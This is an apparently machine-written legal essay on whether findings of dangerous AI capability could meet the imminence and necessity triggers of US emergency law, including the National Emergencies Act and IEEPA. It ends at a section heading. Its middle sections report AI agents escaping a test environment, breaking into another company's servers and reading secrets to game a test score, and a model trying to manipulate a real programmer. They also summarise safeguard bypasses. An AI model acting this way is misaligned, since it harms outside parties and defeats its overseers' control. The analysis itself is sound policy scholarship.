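# Imminence and necessity in emergency-powers law, applied to findings of dangerous AI capability

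## How emergency law decides when a government may act

Emergency powers are legal authorities that a government may use only while a specified kind of threat exists. On 2 December 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, declared on the Senate floor that artificial intelligence is a national emergency. The speech changed no law, because only the president can formally make that declaration, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. No vote followed. Sanders wants a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but it has not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September.

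Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but added, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). That is a good reason to pass a bill, since a legislature with enough votes can act without a crisis. Congress grants an emergency power in advance, but the facts must satisfy a condition, called the trigger, before anyone may use it. These triggers are hard to apply to AI because companies and governments test models for dangerous abilities before anyone has misused them. This work can produce a capability finding, which is a conclusion, from tests or observation, that a model can do or help with something dangerous.

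### What a trigger demands

Why have emergency powers at all? Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, gives two reasons. Nobody expected the crisis, so existing law may not cover it; and Congress, with two chambers that deliberate, cannot always act in time. Emergency powers therefore give the president extra leeway until the crisis passes or Congress catches up, as Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, explains. (Sanders, oddly, used the word to ask for the very thing that emergency powers stand in for, an act of Congress.)

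Triggers vary a good deal in their wording, but whoever applies one has to answer some or all of four questions:

- How grave is the threat?
- How near is it?
- Where does it come from?
- Would ordinary means deal with it?

Few statutes raise all four. One law gives the president access to military construction money only in an emergency that "requires use of the armed forces". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad.

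Imminence is the requirement that the threatened harm be close. This usually means close in time, though some lawyers also count a harm as close when its date is uncertain but the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. Necessity is the requirement that no less drastic measure would deal with the threat. A threat can meet one requirement without meeting the other. A fire in a wastepaper basket is an imminent danger, but pulling down the building is unnecessary because a bucket of water would put the fire out. A dam that engineers expect to fail at some point in the next twenty years poses no imminent flood, but draining the reservoir may be the only way to save the valley. International law imposes both requirements on a state that strikes first in self-defence, under a test named after the steamboat *Caroline*.

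The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress, gives a slightly different list: suddenness, gravity, the need for an immediate response, and perception, meaning who gets to discern the emergency. Perception concerns the decision-maker rather than the threat, but it can matter more than the other three, because a strict trigger does little if the official who wants the power is also the only judge of whether the facts satisfy it.

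The same briefing uses the constitutional scholar Edward Corwin's definition of emergencies as conditions too unstable or too rare to be dealt with "according to rule". The briefing therefore excludes natural disasters, which federal relief programmes have long handled under standing arrangements. On this view, whether something is an emergency depends partly on existing law. A dangerous AI model would be more of an emergency in a country with no AI statute than in one whose regulator had a procedure for it.

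### The National Emergencies Act

Until 1976, American presidents declared emergencies more or less as they liked and seldom ended them. In 1973, a Senate committee counted about 470 provisions of federal law that gave the executive extraordinary authority in an emergency. Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 and Harry Truman's Korean War emergency of 1950 were both still in force in 1974.

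Congress responded with a procedural statute, the *National Emergencies Act* (1976). The president declares a national emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress at once and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The declaration only makes available powers already contained in other statutes, 137 provisions by Goitein's count, on subjects from agriculture to the control of communications facilities. Before anyone may use these powers, the president must specify which provisions the government will act under.

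An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless, within the ninety days before, the president publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. The president can also end it by proclamation, and Congress can end it by joint resolution. The Act's text requires each chamber to "meet to consider a vote" on termination every six months. In practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act: Expedited Procedures in the House and Senate*, the chambers treat this as a chance to vote if a member introduces a resolution.

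These checks have turned out weak. Congress originally reserved the right to end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held such legislative vetoes unconstitutional, so a president can now veto a resolution ending an emergency, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto. In *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* (2026), Berkeley law professor Elena Chachko counts 54 emergencies still active, up from 30 in 2013.

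Congress deliberately left "emergency" undefined in the Act. The House bill would have required the president to find a proclamation "essential" to the defence of the Constitution and to the safety or well-being of the country. A Senate committee removed that language because its members thought it was vague and too generous to presidents, who might read it as a new grant of power. They reported that they had made "no attempt to define when a declaration of national emergency is proper". The Congressional Research Service's *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act* (2019) recounts this history and concludes that a declaration's validity may depend on the separate statute whose powers the president wants to use.

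A court that insisted on a definition of "emergency" could use the dictionary's, which is roughly a sudden, unforeseen danger to the nation that calls for prompt action. AI fits this definition awkwardly, because a danger that prominent scientists have repeatedly warned about in public is hard to call unforeseen. According to Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, Sanders planned to cite warnings of human extinction from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A particular ability in a particular model may still be unforeseen, however. A court might also decline to apply any definition, either because it considers the matter a political question or because it finds that Congress left the decision to the president.

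Two episodes show that the limits on emergency action lie mainly in the specific power a president uses, rather than in the declaration of an emergency. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the southern border and remarked, "I didn't need to do this." Despite this admission about necessity, efforts in Congress to end the emergency failed. In 2022 President Biden relied on an emergency power to forgive student debt. The Supreme Court blocked the plan because, as Goitein recounts, the power covered only smaller changes to the terms of loans. The existence of an emergency did not decide the case. A president who wanted to declare an AI emergency would therefore find no test of imminence or necessity in the National Emergencies Act, but would have to act within the limits of the statute that the declaration made available.

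### Imminent danger before 1976

Despite the missing definition, American law has been exacting about emergencies from the start. Article I, section 10 of the Constitution forbids a state to engage in war without the consent of Congress, unless the state has actually been invaded or is "in such imminent Danger as will not admit of delay".

Justice Levi Woodbury took those words literally in his dissent in *Luther v. Borden* (1849), a case about Rhode Island's use of martial law against a rival state government. The state had had time to apply to Congress and the president for help, its courts were still sitting, and most of the rebels had gone home. Woodbury reasoned that a danger does not forbid delay if it leaves time to ask for help. On this reading, imminence depends on whether there is still time to go to whoever would normally decide. A dissent is not binding, but two years later a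 majority of the Court applied much the same test.

That case, *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), concerned a New York merchant named Harmony who set out for Mexico with wagons of goods before news of the Mexican War had reached him. He followed the American army and traded lawfully in the territory it held. When he decided to go no further, the commander, Colonel Doniphan, had Lieutenant-Colonel Mitchell force him to march with the troops towards the city of Chihuahua, about 300 miles away. The army used his mules and wagons in battle, and Mexican authorities confiscated his goods after the Americans left. Harmony sued Mitchell, and a jury awarded him about $90,800.

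The Supreme Court upheld the award. An officer may take private property to keep it from the enemy or to put it to public use, Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote, but the danger must be "immediate and impending", or the need so urgent that the civil authorities would act too late. "It is the emergency that gives the right," and the officer has to prove the emergency. Doniphan's camp was under no threat. He wanted the wagons for a distant expedition, and Taney held that even a bold and patriotic plan did not justify taking them without a present danger. Rumours that Harmony meant to trade with the enemy did not justify it either, because nobody had produced evidence that he intended to.

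Two parts of the reasoning bear on capability findings, and they support opposite conclusions. The first comes from the trial judge, whose instructions the Court approved. He had explained that a "contingent or remote" peril could not be enough, because property on a frontier is always more or less exposed to capture and the army could then seize anything there at any time. A developer could similarly argue that any very capable model is always somewhat exposed to misuse, so if exposure were enough, the government could use its emergency power at any time.

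Taney was fairly generous to officials on evidence, however. The court must judge the facts as they appeared to the officer at the time, and an officer with reasonable grounds to believe in an immediate peril is not liable if the information later proves false. Careful tests on a model may well provide better information than a colonel in Chihuahua could expect from his scouts. But the rule excuses only mistakes about whether the peril is immediate, so it would not protect an official who knows that the tests show only a possible peril.

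In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the Supreme Court reviewed the military trial of a civilian. The army had arrested Lambdin Milligan in Indiana during the Civil War, and a military commission had sentenced him to death while the state's ordinary courts were open. The government's lawyers pointed out that Confederate forces had threatened Indiana with invasion and might do so again. The majority rejected this argument: "Martial law cannot arise from a threatened invasion." The necessity had to be "actual and present", and the invasion had to be real and serious enough to close the courts.

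All nine justices agreed that Milligan should go free, but only five signed that reasoning. The other four thought that, in a war that had already reached parts of the country and left the rest exposed, Congress could decide where the public danger was great and imminent enough for military trials. Congress had not done so for Indiana. The Court was thus one vote short of accepting that a threat could be enough if the legislature had judged it to be.

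The majority opinion in *Milligan* looks stricter than *Mitchell*. An impending danger would have justified taking Harmony's mules under *Mitchell*, but only an enemy's arrival would justify replacing the courts under *Milligan*. It is sensible to require a closer danger the more ordinary law a measure displaces, though two cases are thin support for a general rule. Under that rule, a temporary hold on the release of one AI model would be easier to defend than, say, the seizure of a company.

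### Who judges the danger

An earlier decision supports the opposite conclusion. During the War of 1812 a New York militiaman named Mott ignored the president's call to service. A court-martial fined him, a deputy marshal named Martin seized his property to collect the fine, and Mott sued to get it back. The statute let the president call out the militia in case of invasion or "imminent danger of invasion". The case raised the questions of whether any such danger existed and whether Mott could dispute it.

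In the Supreme Court's *Martin v. Mott* (1827), Justice Joseph Story held that the president alone decides whether the emergency has arisen, and that his decision is "conclusive upon all other persons". Story reasoned that if soldiers could stop to weigh the evidence, the enemy might win in the meantime. The evidence might also fall short of strict proof, or be too secret to disclose. Story relied on elections and a watchful Congress to guard against abuse. He also accepted early action, since one of the best ways to repel an invasion is to have troops ready "before the invader himself has reached the soil".

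In *Mitchell*, by contrast, a jury could second-guess Colonel Doniphan's decision in the field because no law had entrusted him with discretion over private property. Taney wrote that if one had, Doniphan's order would have protected Mitchell even if Doniphan had abused that discretion. Without such a law, the emergency had to be real, and a jury could decide whether it was. Whether the words "imminent danger" set a hard or soft limit therefore depends on whether Congress has given the judgement to the official who acts.

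Scholars and judges still dispute how far *Martin* reaches. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *Martin v. Mott*, quote the political scientist Clinton Rossiter, who read the case to mean that courts cannot question a president's decision to use military force at home. Vladeck (2025), in *Bonus 183*, counters that no Supreme Court case, including *Martin*, bars judges from checking whether the facts support the president's decision. The Ninth Circuit took a middle position in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), a provisional ruling on the National Guard in Los Angeles, concluding that judges may review the president's finding but must be "highly deferential". The Supreme Court later tentatively concluded in *Trump v. Illinois* that the president lacked authority for a similar deployment. Chachko reads that decision as one of a run of cases in which judges have grown less willing to accept claims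 of an emergency on trust.

For AI, this division of labour could matter as much as the wording of any trigger. Much of the evidence about a dangerous model would be technical, confidential or both. Evidence of that kind led Story to defer, and it also makes a pretext hardest for outsiders to notice. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of AI catastrophe may make emergency powers normal "before any actual emergency occurs".

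Whether that would be an abuse depends on what counts as an actual emergency. The people who wrote these tests had invasions, floods, bank runs and hostile governments in mind. In most of those cases, events are already under way or someone already intends harm. A latent capability is a dangerous ability that a model has but that has not yet caused harm, and there may be no one who intends to use it and no date when harm is expected. Is such a capability an "immediate and impending" danger, or is it remote and contingent until somebody uses it?

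## What a finding of dangerous capability shows, and what it leaves open

A finding of "dangerous capability" may mean that a model carried out a dangerous task in a test, that its developer cannot rule out its ability to do so, that people can get past its safeguards, or that it did something dangerous without being asked. These findings support quite different claims about how close the harm is.

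### Four kinds of finding

The clearest evidence that a model has a dangerous capability is seeing the model use it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which the US developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had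 beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. In the Mythos Preview test, however, AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, so the result is good evidence of the model's ability but not that anybody outside the test intends to use it.

Sometimes a developer can say only that it cannot rule out an ability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy requires these protections if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if the company has not established that the model is far enough below that threshold.

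The evidence included a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, all of which contained critical failures. The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 points, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable. The result was below 2.8, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the danger. That caution seems fair with groups this small.

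When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The protections included filters on weapons-related answers and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*) and said it might relax the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

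More than a year later, Anthropic had still not settled the question for its newer models. Its policy now has a very similar threshold for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1, and in July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached it. In its safety assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, so it assumes that its most capable models do and protects them accordingly. It is more confident that Mythos 5.1 falls short of a higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists able to help a well-funded team design a new weapon. The precaution has lasted because nobody can show that the danger is absent, and national emergencies come to be renewed every year for the same reason.

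A company may impose this rule on itself, but emergency law has usually put the burden of proof on whoever claims the emergency. In *Mitchell v. Harmony*, the officer who took the wagons had to prove that there was one. "We cannot rule it out" would not have satisfied Chief Justice Taney, although it may be enough under a statute that leaves the judgement to the president.

A developer may also accept that its model has dangerous capabilities and rely on safeguards to keep users from reaching them. A safeguard bypass gets a model to do what those safeguards should block. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure what it costs to reliably get each one to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for under $300, while the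 safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

FAR.AI published this in July 2026. A month earlier, Amazon researchers had found a bypass of Fable 5, which prompted the Commerce Department to restrict the model briefly, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic may have fixed the weakness by July, or FAR.AI may have tried other methods. Either way, "held" means that one team's attempts failed at one time. The importance of a successful bypass also depends on what the model can do, since getting past the safeguards of a model that knows little about weapons does not help anyone much.

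Finally, a model may act dangerously on its own. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts on two simulated networks with seven models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those attempts. In one, Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real programmer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour and had given the models access to the open internet, a combination unavailable to the public.

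AISI later tested for the same behaviour in a fully simulated setting and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Such findings matter to lawyers because most tests of imminence concern whether somebody intends harm, and these attempts required no such person.

### From ability to harm

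A dangerous capability can injure people only if someone gets access to the model, its safeguards fail, and either a person decides to act or the model acts by itself. There must also be a vulnerable target whose defences fail.

Suppose a widely used model can find and exploit a flaw in software that many hospitals run. The harm is an attack within the next 30 days that disables a hospital's computers for days. The numbers in the table are invented. Each is the chance that a link holds, given that the links above it have held.

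| Link in the chain | At first | After a public bypass | After the bypass and a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile person can use the model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The safeguards fail | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The person attacks within 30 days | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The hospital's software has the flaw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The hospital's defences fail | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of serious harm | 0.18% | 3.24% | 0.32% |

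The first result comes from multiplying 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, which gives 0.0018, or roughly 1 in 560. Then somebody posts a working bypass online. The safeguards now fail nine times in ten, and attacking becomes more tempting because it takes less effort. The chance of serious harm rises eighteenfold, to about 1 in 31. If the software's maker then fixes the flaw and nearly all hospitals install the fix, the chance drops to about 1 in 310, even though the bypass still works. (This assumes that the patch arrives at once. A patch on day 20 would leave hospitals exposed for most of the month, and a capable model might find another flaw.)

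The model is equally capable in all three columns, so an official who knew only that it could exploit the flaw could not tell a risk of 1 in 560 from one of 1 in 31. The risk also depends on how well the safeguards work, which a separate test could measure, and on how likely somebody is to attack, which nobody could learn by testing the model.

The choice of 30 days also matters. If the first column's risk stayed the same every month, it would add up to about 2% over a year and 10% over five years. An official could reasonably call such a danger remote this month and still want something done about it. Whether a danger meets a legal requirement of imminence depends mostly on the risk in the near term, while the case for acting on a latent capability often rests on the risk over years.

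Errors in these figures multiply. If the four smaller numbers in the first column were all too low by a factor of two, the true risk would be sixteen times higher, nearly as large a change as the bypass caused. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI risks are a poor fit for planning by likelihood, since experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when advanced AI will arrive and abilities can emerge abruptly. It describes developers' thresholds as tripwires that set off an agreed response when crossed, without anyone having to predict when harm will come. That suits a company's safety policy, but it doesn't help an official who has to make that prediction because the statute requires an imminent threat.

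The comparison between columns is more reliable than any single figure, because an error in a link that stays the same affects both equally. Officials may be fairly sure that a public bypass has made an attack many times more likely, even if they cannot say how likely it is.

A dangerous capability can become available to more people even if the developer restricts access to the model that caused the concern. Competitors make progress, and some publish their models for anyone to download. In tests during 2025, these open-weight models trailed the leading ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. AISI later measured a smaller gap, but cautioned that this did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Restricting one model may therefore give people several months to patch software, which is valuable if they use the time.

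### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running difficult hacking tests on several models with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. The models ran as many separate agents (copies that work through a task step by step). The agents were supposed to stay off the internet and work alone, but they went online and worked together. Agents that were stuck on their tasks searched other companies' systems for the answers (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

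The main intrusion took place between 10 and 13 July. Over a weekend the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff linked the alarm to the break-in the next day, and the company admitted its role on 21 July.

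The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They got into an account on another cloud service and into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. These figures come from OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the company's public models or datasets, though the company was still checking whether the breach had reached customers' data.

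The incident did real harm to a company, but the harm was modest compared with the invasions and bank runs for which emergency laws were written. It went beyond a latent capability because every condition for harm was met. The agents had the ability and found a way out, the restrictions failed, the agents acted without instructions to attack Hugging Face, the target was vulnerable, and its defences did not stop them in time. While the intrusion was under way, the danger was not "contingent or remote", in the words of the trial judge in *Mitchell*.

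The incident's implications for the future are less clear. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. The company also locked away the research model and delayed some of its training runs. An official who wanted to use an emergency power in August could have pointed to a past injury and good evidence that something similar could happen again, but not to a particular impending attack.

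The six weeks or so beforehand are perhaps more instructive, because there was evidence of both ability and misbehaviour but no outside victim. In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. A power to act early would have been most useful during these weeks, but its user would also have found imminence hardest to prove then.

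### Why findings err in both directions

Tests can miss an ability because the testers fail to draw it out. Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. When AISI tried a newer version of the same model, it finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and doubled its successes on The Last Ones to 6 of 10. AISI had also capped how much text the model could process in each attempt, and performance was still improving at the cap. A government that relied on the first result would have underestimated the model within months, even though no new product had come out.

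Refusals also make a model look less able than it is, so Anthropic ran its biology tests of Mythos 5.1 on an earlier version without safeguards. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic thinks the effect is too small to change its conclusions. Human testers add uncertainty too, since two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and a third gave it a zero. In an outside review, MCNAIR observes that Anthropic's case for placing the model below CB-2 depends mostly on the model's failures in sessions with human testers. A better-prepared tester might have got more out of it.

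Other tests exaggerate the danger because they are easier than the real task. AISI's simulated networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The gap between test and real task is probably wider in biology. Participants in Anthropic's trial only wrote plans, while a real attacker would also need materials, persistence and hands-on laboratory skill. Anthropic describes written trials as "substantially weaker proxies" for real-world scenarios.

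Its trial also compared people using Opus 4 with people using basic internet resources, but a person who lost access to Opus 4 would presumably turn to another model. Another group in the trial used Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, and scored 42%. The Opus 4 group scored 1.5 times as high as the Sonnet 4 group, compared with 2.53 times as high as the group using internet resources. The smaller ratio is more relevant to a government considering blocking a single model.

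Models may also behave differently when tested, which can lead a finding to overstate or understate the danger. A model that recognises a test might hold back, or it might do things that it would avoid if it treated the consequences as real. The July incident offers some evidence that test conditions can produce dangerous behaviour. The test contained 898 tasks, of which OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face for days, because they had read a public description of the scoring and concluded that the answer alone would not count. OpenAI's version of the test did not score answers that way, so the extra intrusion gained them nothing.

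The incident may exaggerate the danger of the same model in normal use as a chatbot, because ordinary users don't set it impossible tasks with enormous computing power and weak safeguards. That difference is less reassuring when it comes to developers, who will keep running difficult tests on their newest models.

### Three invented cases

Real incidents involve disputed facts, so it helps to test each law on simpler cases. Wasil, Smith and colleagues used a similar method in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) to examine whether the US government could detect and respond to AI threats. Their scenarios included a model that escapes human control and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Like the three scenarios below, these were meant to be plausible, not necessarily likely. In each of the three, a US company trained the model in the United States.

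In the unreleased model case, tests show that a new model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The developer keeps the model on secure servers, only a few employees can use it, and nobody appears to be trying to steal it. The developer hasn't decided when to release it. The potential harm is enormous, but the chain of events that would lead to it stops at the first step as long as the security holds.

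In the bypassed model case, the model has millions of users in many countries. Outside researchers find a way to bypass its safeguards and get it to help with serious cyberattacks, and they tell the developer and the government privately. The developer thinks a fix will take about two weeks. Nobody knows of any misuse, but someone could leak the method or discover it independently at any time, as in the second column of the table.

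In the escaped model case, a model leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's network. It copies some files and does little other damage. The developer has stopped the test but cannot yet tell whether the model left itself a way back in or reached any other systems. This resembles the July incident when the people in charge knew that something had gone wrong but not how far it had spread.

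## What counts as an "unusual and extraordinary threat" under IEEPA

A president who wanted to act on one of these cases without waiting for Congress would probably look first at IEEPA, the emergency statute that presidents use most. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least largely from abroad. A dangerous AI model is fairly easy to describe as unusual and extraordinary, but much harder to describe as foreign when a US company trained it in the United States.

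Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to limit presidents' use of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which gave them control over commerce with wartime enemies. Congress had extended the 1917 Act to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s, and it became the main instrument of Cold War sanctions, as Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) recount in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. Presidents also used it to restrict exports and to discourage people from hoarding gold. The 1977 changes confined the old Act to wartime and copied most of its powers into IEEPA for use in peacetime, subject to new conditions.

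### The words of the trigger

Those conditions are in section 1701 of the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*. Judge Richard Taranto, dissenting in the Federal Circuit's *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025), a case about President Trump's tariffs, counted four:

- There is an unusual and extraordinary threat to the country's security, its foreign policy or its economy.
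- The threat has its source "in whole or substantial part" outside the country.
- The president declares a national emergency about that threat.
- The president uses the powers to "deal with" that threat and for no other purpose.

Congress did not define "unusual" or "extraordinary". In ordinary English these words describe how rare or large a threat is, not how soon it will arrive. The word "imminent" does not appear in the trigger, section 1701. It appears elsewhere in IEEPA, in an exemption for gifts of food, clothing and medicine, which the president may override to protect American forces facing "imminent involvement in hostilities". Congress had also used the word in the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary import surcharge to prevent an "imminent and significant" fall in the dollar. Since Congress had explicitly required imminence in an economic law, a court would have little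 reason to read it into section 1701.

Unlike the other IEEPA powers, confiscation requires more than a threat. The president may take ownership of foreign property only when the United States is fighting a war or has been attacked by a foreign country or its nationals. A threat is enough to freeze the same property, in which case the owner keeps title but cannot use the property. *Mitchell* and *Milligan* similarly suggested that a more drastic measure needs a closer danger.

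Necessity appears only in IEEPA's reporting rules. Immediately after using the powers, the president must tell Congress why the circumstances amount to an unusual and extraordinary threat, and why the president "believes such actions are necessary". Section 1701, which sets the conditions for using the powers, does not require milder measures to have failed first. Trump's February 2025 orders imposing tariffs over drug trafficking included a finding that other tariff powers were inadequate, as the Federal Circuit majority noted, but section 1701 did not require that finding.

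The kind of harm would also qualify. Help with a biological weapon would threaten national security, and a wave of attacks on hospitals or banks would threaten the economy as well. So a capability finding could satisfy the first item on Taranto's list even if nobody could say when the harm would come, as long as the danger was out of the ordinary.

### "Rare and brief"

The House committee that drafted IEEPA intended a narrower use of emergency powers. Its 1977 report described emergencies as by nature "rare and brief" and distinguished them from normal, continuing problems. The committee expected a president to declare an emergency only in response to specific circumstances that amounted to a real one, and to end it once those circumstances had passed.

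Presidents have not used the Act that way. Casey and colleagues count 69 emergencies declared under it by January 2024, 39 of which were still in force. Such emergencies often last nearly a decade. President Carter declared the first in 1979, after Iranian militants took the staff of the US embassy hostage. The hostages came home in 1981, but the emergency is now in its fifth decade. Until 2023 Congress had never tried to end an IEEPA emergency, and it has often told presidents to use the Act for sanctions.

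Presidents first used IEEPA against foreign governments, and later against terrorists, hackers and people connected with the International Criminal Court. On the Notice & Comment blog, Chachko counts sixteen national emergencies in the past fifteen years, under IEEPA and other laws, that addressed at least partly domestic concerns. Thirteen of them came in the last five years.

Opponents of the tariffs used the committee's view against Trump. The Brennan Center argued in a Supreme Court brief that long-standing trade imbalances could not be an unusual and extraordinary threat. A developer could adapt this argument. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was the only model that had succeeded against AISI's simulated company network, but by December OpenAI's models had beaten AISI's hardest one. An ability that several companies' models share is no longer very unusual, even if it could do great damage.

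The argument is good against an emergency about AI progress in general, which looks like a normal, continuing problem. It is weaker against an emergency about a particular event, such as the discovery that anybody can bypass the safeguards of a model with millions of users. In both cases, it relies on a committee report and conflicts with nearly fifty years of practice that Congress has mostly tolerated. For example, a president declared the spread of nuclear weapons an unusual and extraordinary threat even though it was not a new problem.

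### Emergencies over capability alone

In November 1994, President Bill Clinton issued Executive Order 12938, which declared an emergency over the proliferation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the means of delivering them. He acted on the risk that more governments and groups would become able to carry out an attack, and the order did not identify a planned one. Later presidents have kept the emergency in effect for three decades.

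Proliferation is the closest precedent for the unreleased model case, since a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon also adds to the number of people able to use one. Unlike the unreleased model case, though, proliferation involves people who are trying to buy, build or sell weapons, so there is already some evidence of intent.

President Biden relied on a more distant danger in August 2023. In Executive Order 14105, he identified the threat as the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. The technologies were semiconductors, quantum computing and AI, and the only country of concern was China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Biden told the Treasury to restrict American investment that might speed up this progress.

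The Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. They forbid Americans from investing in a Chinese developer of an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a system can do, but officials can apply the thresholds without testing the system. In December 2025 Congress wrote a version of the scheme into the annual defence act, so the restrictions no longer depend on the emergency alone.

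Executive Order 14105 is among the strongest precedents for acting on latent capability. It treated a rival's growing ability as the threat, without requiring a weapon, an incident or even a finished model. But a president set this precedent, and the Supreme Court has never considered whether a threat of that kind is enough under IEEPA.

A third emergency dates from April 2015, when President Obama declared in Executive Order 13694 that malicious cyber activity by people abroad was an unusual and extraordinary threat. On his last full day in office in January 2021, Trump used this emergency to order rules requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers. In October 2023, Biden extended its use to AI. In Executive Order 14110, he told the Commerce Department to propose that cloud companies report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large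 model capable of helping with malicious hacking. Until the department settled on a technical definition, this meant a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on one very powerful cluster of machines.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation left Obama's emergency in place, so a later president could use it to issue a similar order.

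Section 1701 requires a new declaration for any new threat. Biden treated the foreign training of powerful models as part of the existing threat from hackers and made no new declaration. That was reasonable for models that foreign hackers might use, but it would be hard to justify in the escaped model case, which involves no hacker.

Executive Order 14110 also required American developers to report on their own large models, but Biden based that requirement on the Defense Production Act rather than IEEPA. His lawyers evidently did not think IEEPA would reach an American company training a model in the United States.

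### What the tariff rulings decided

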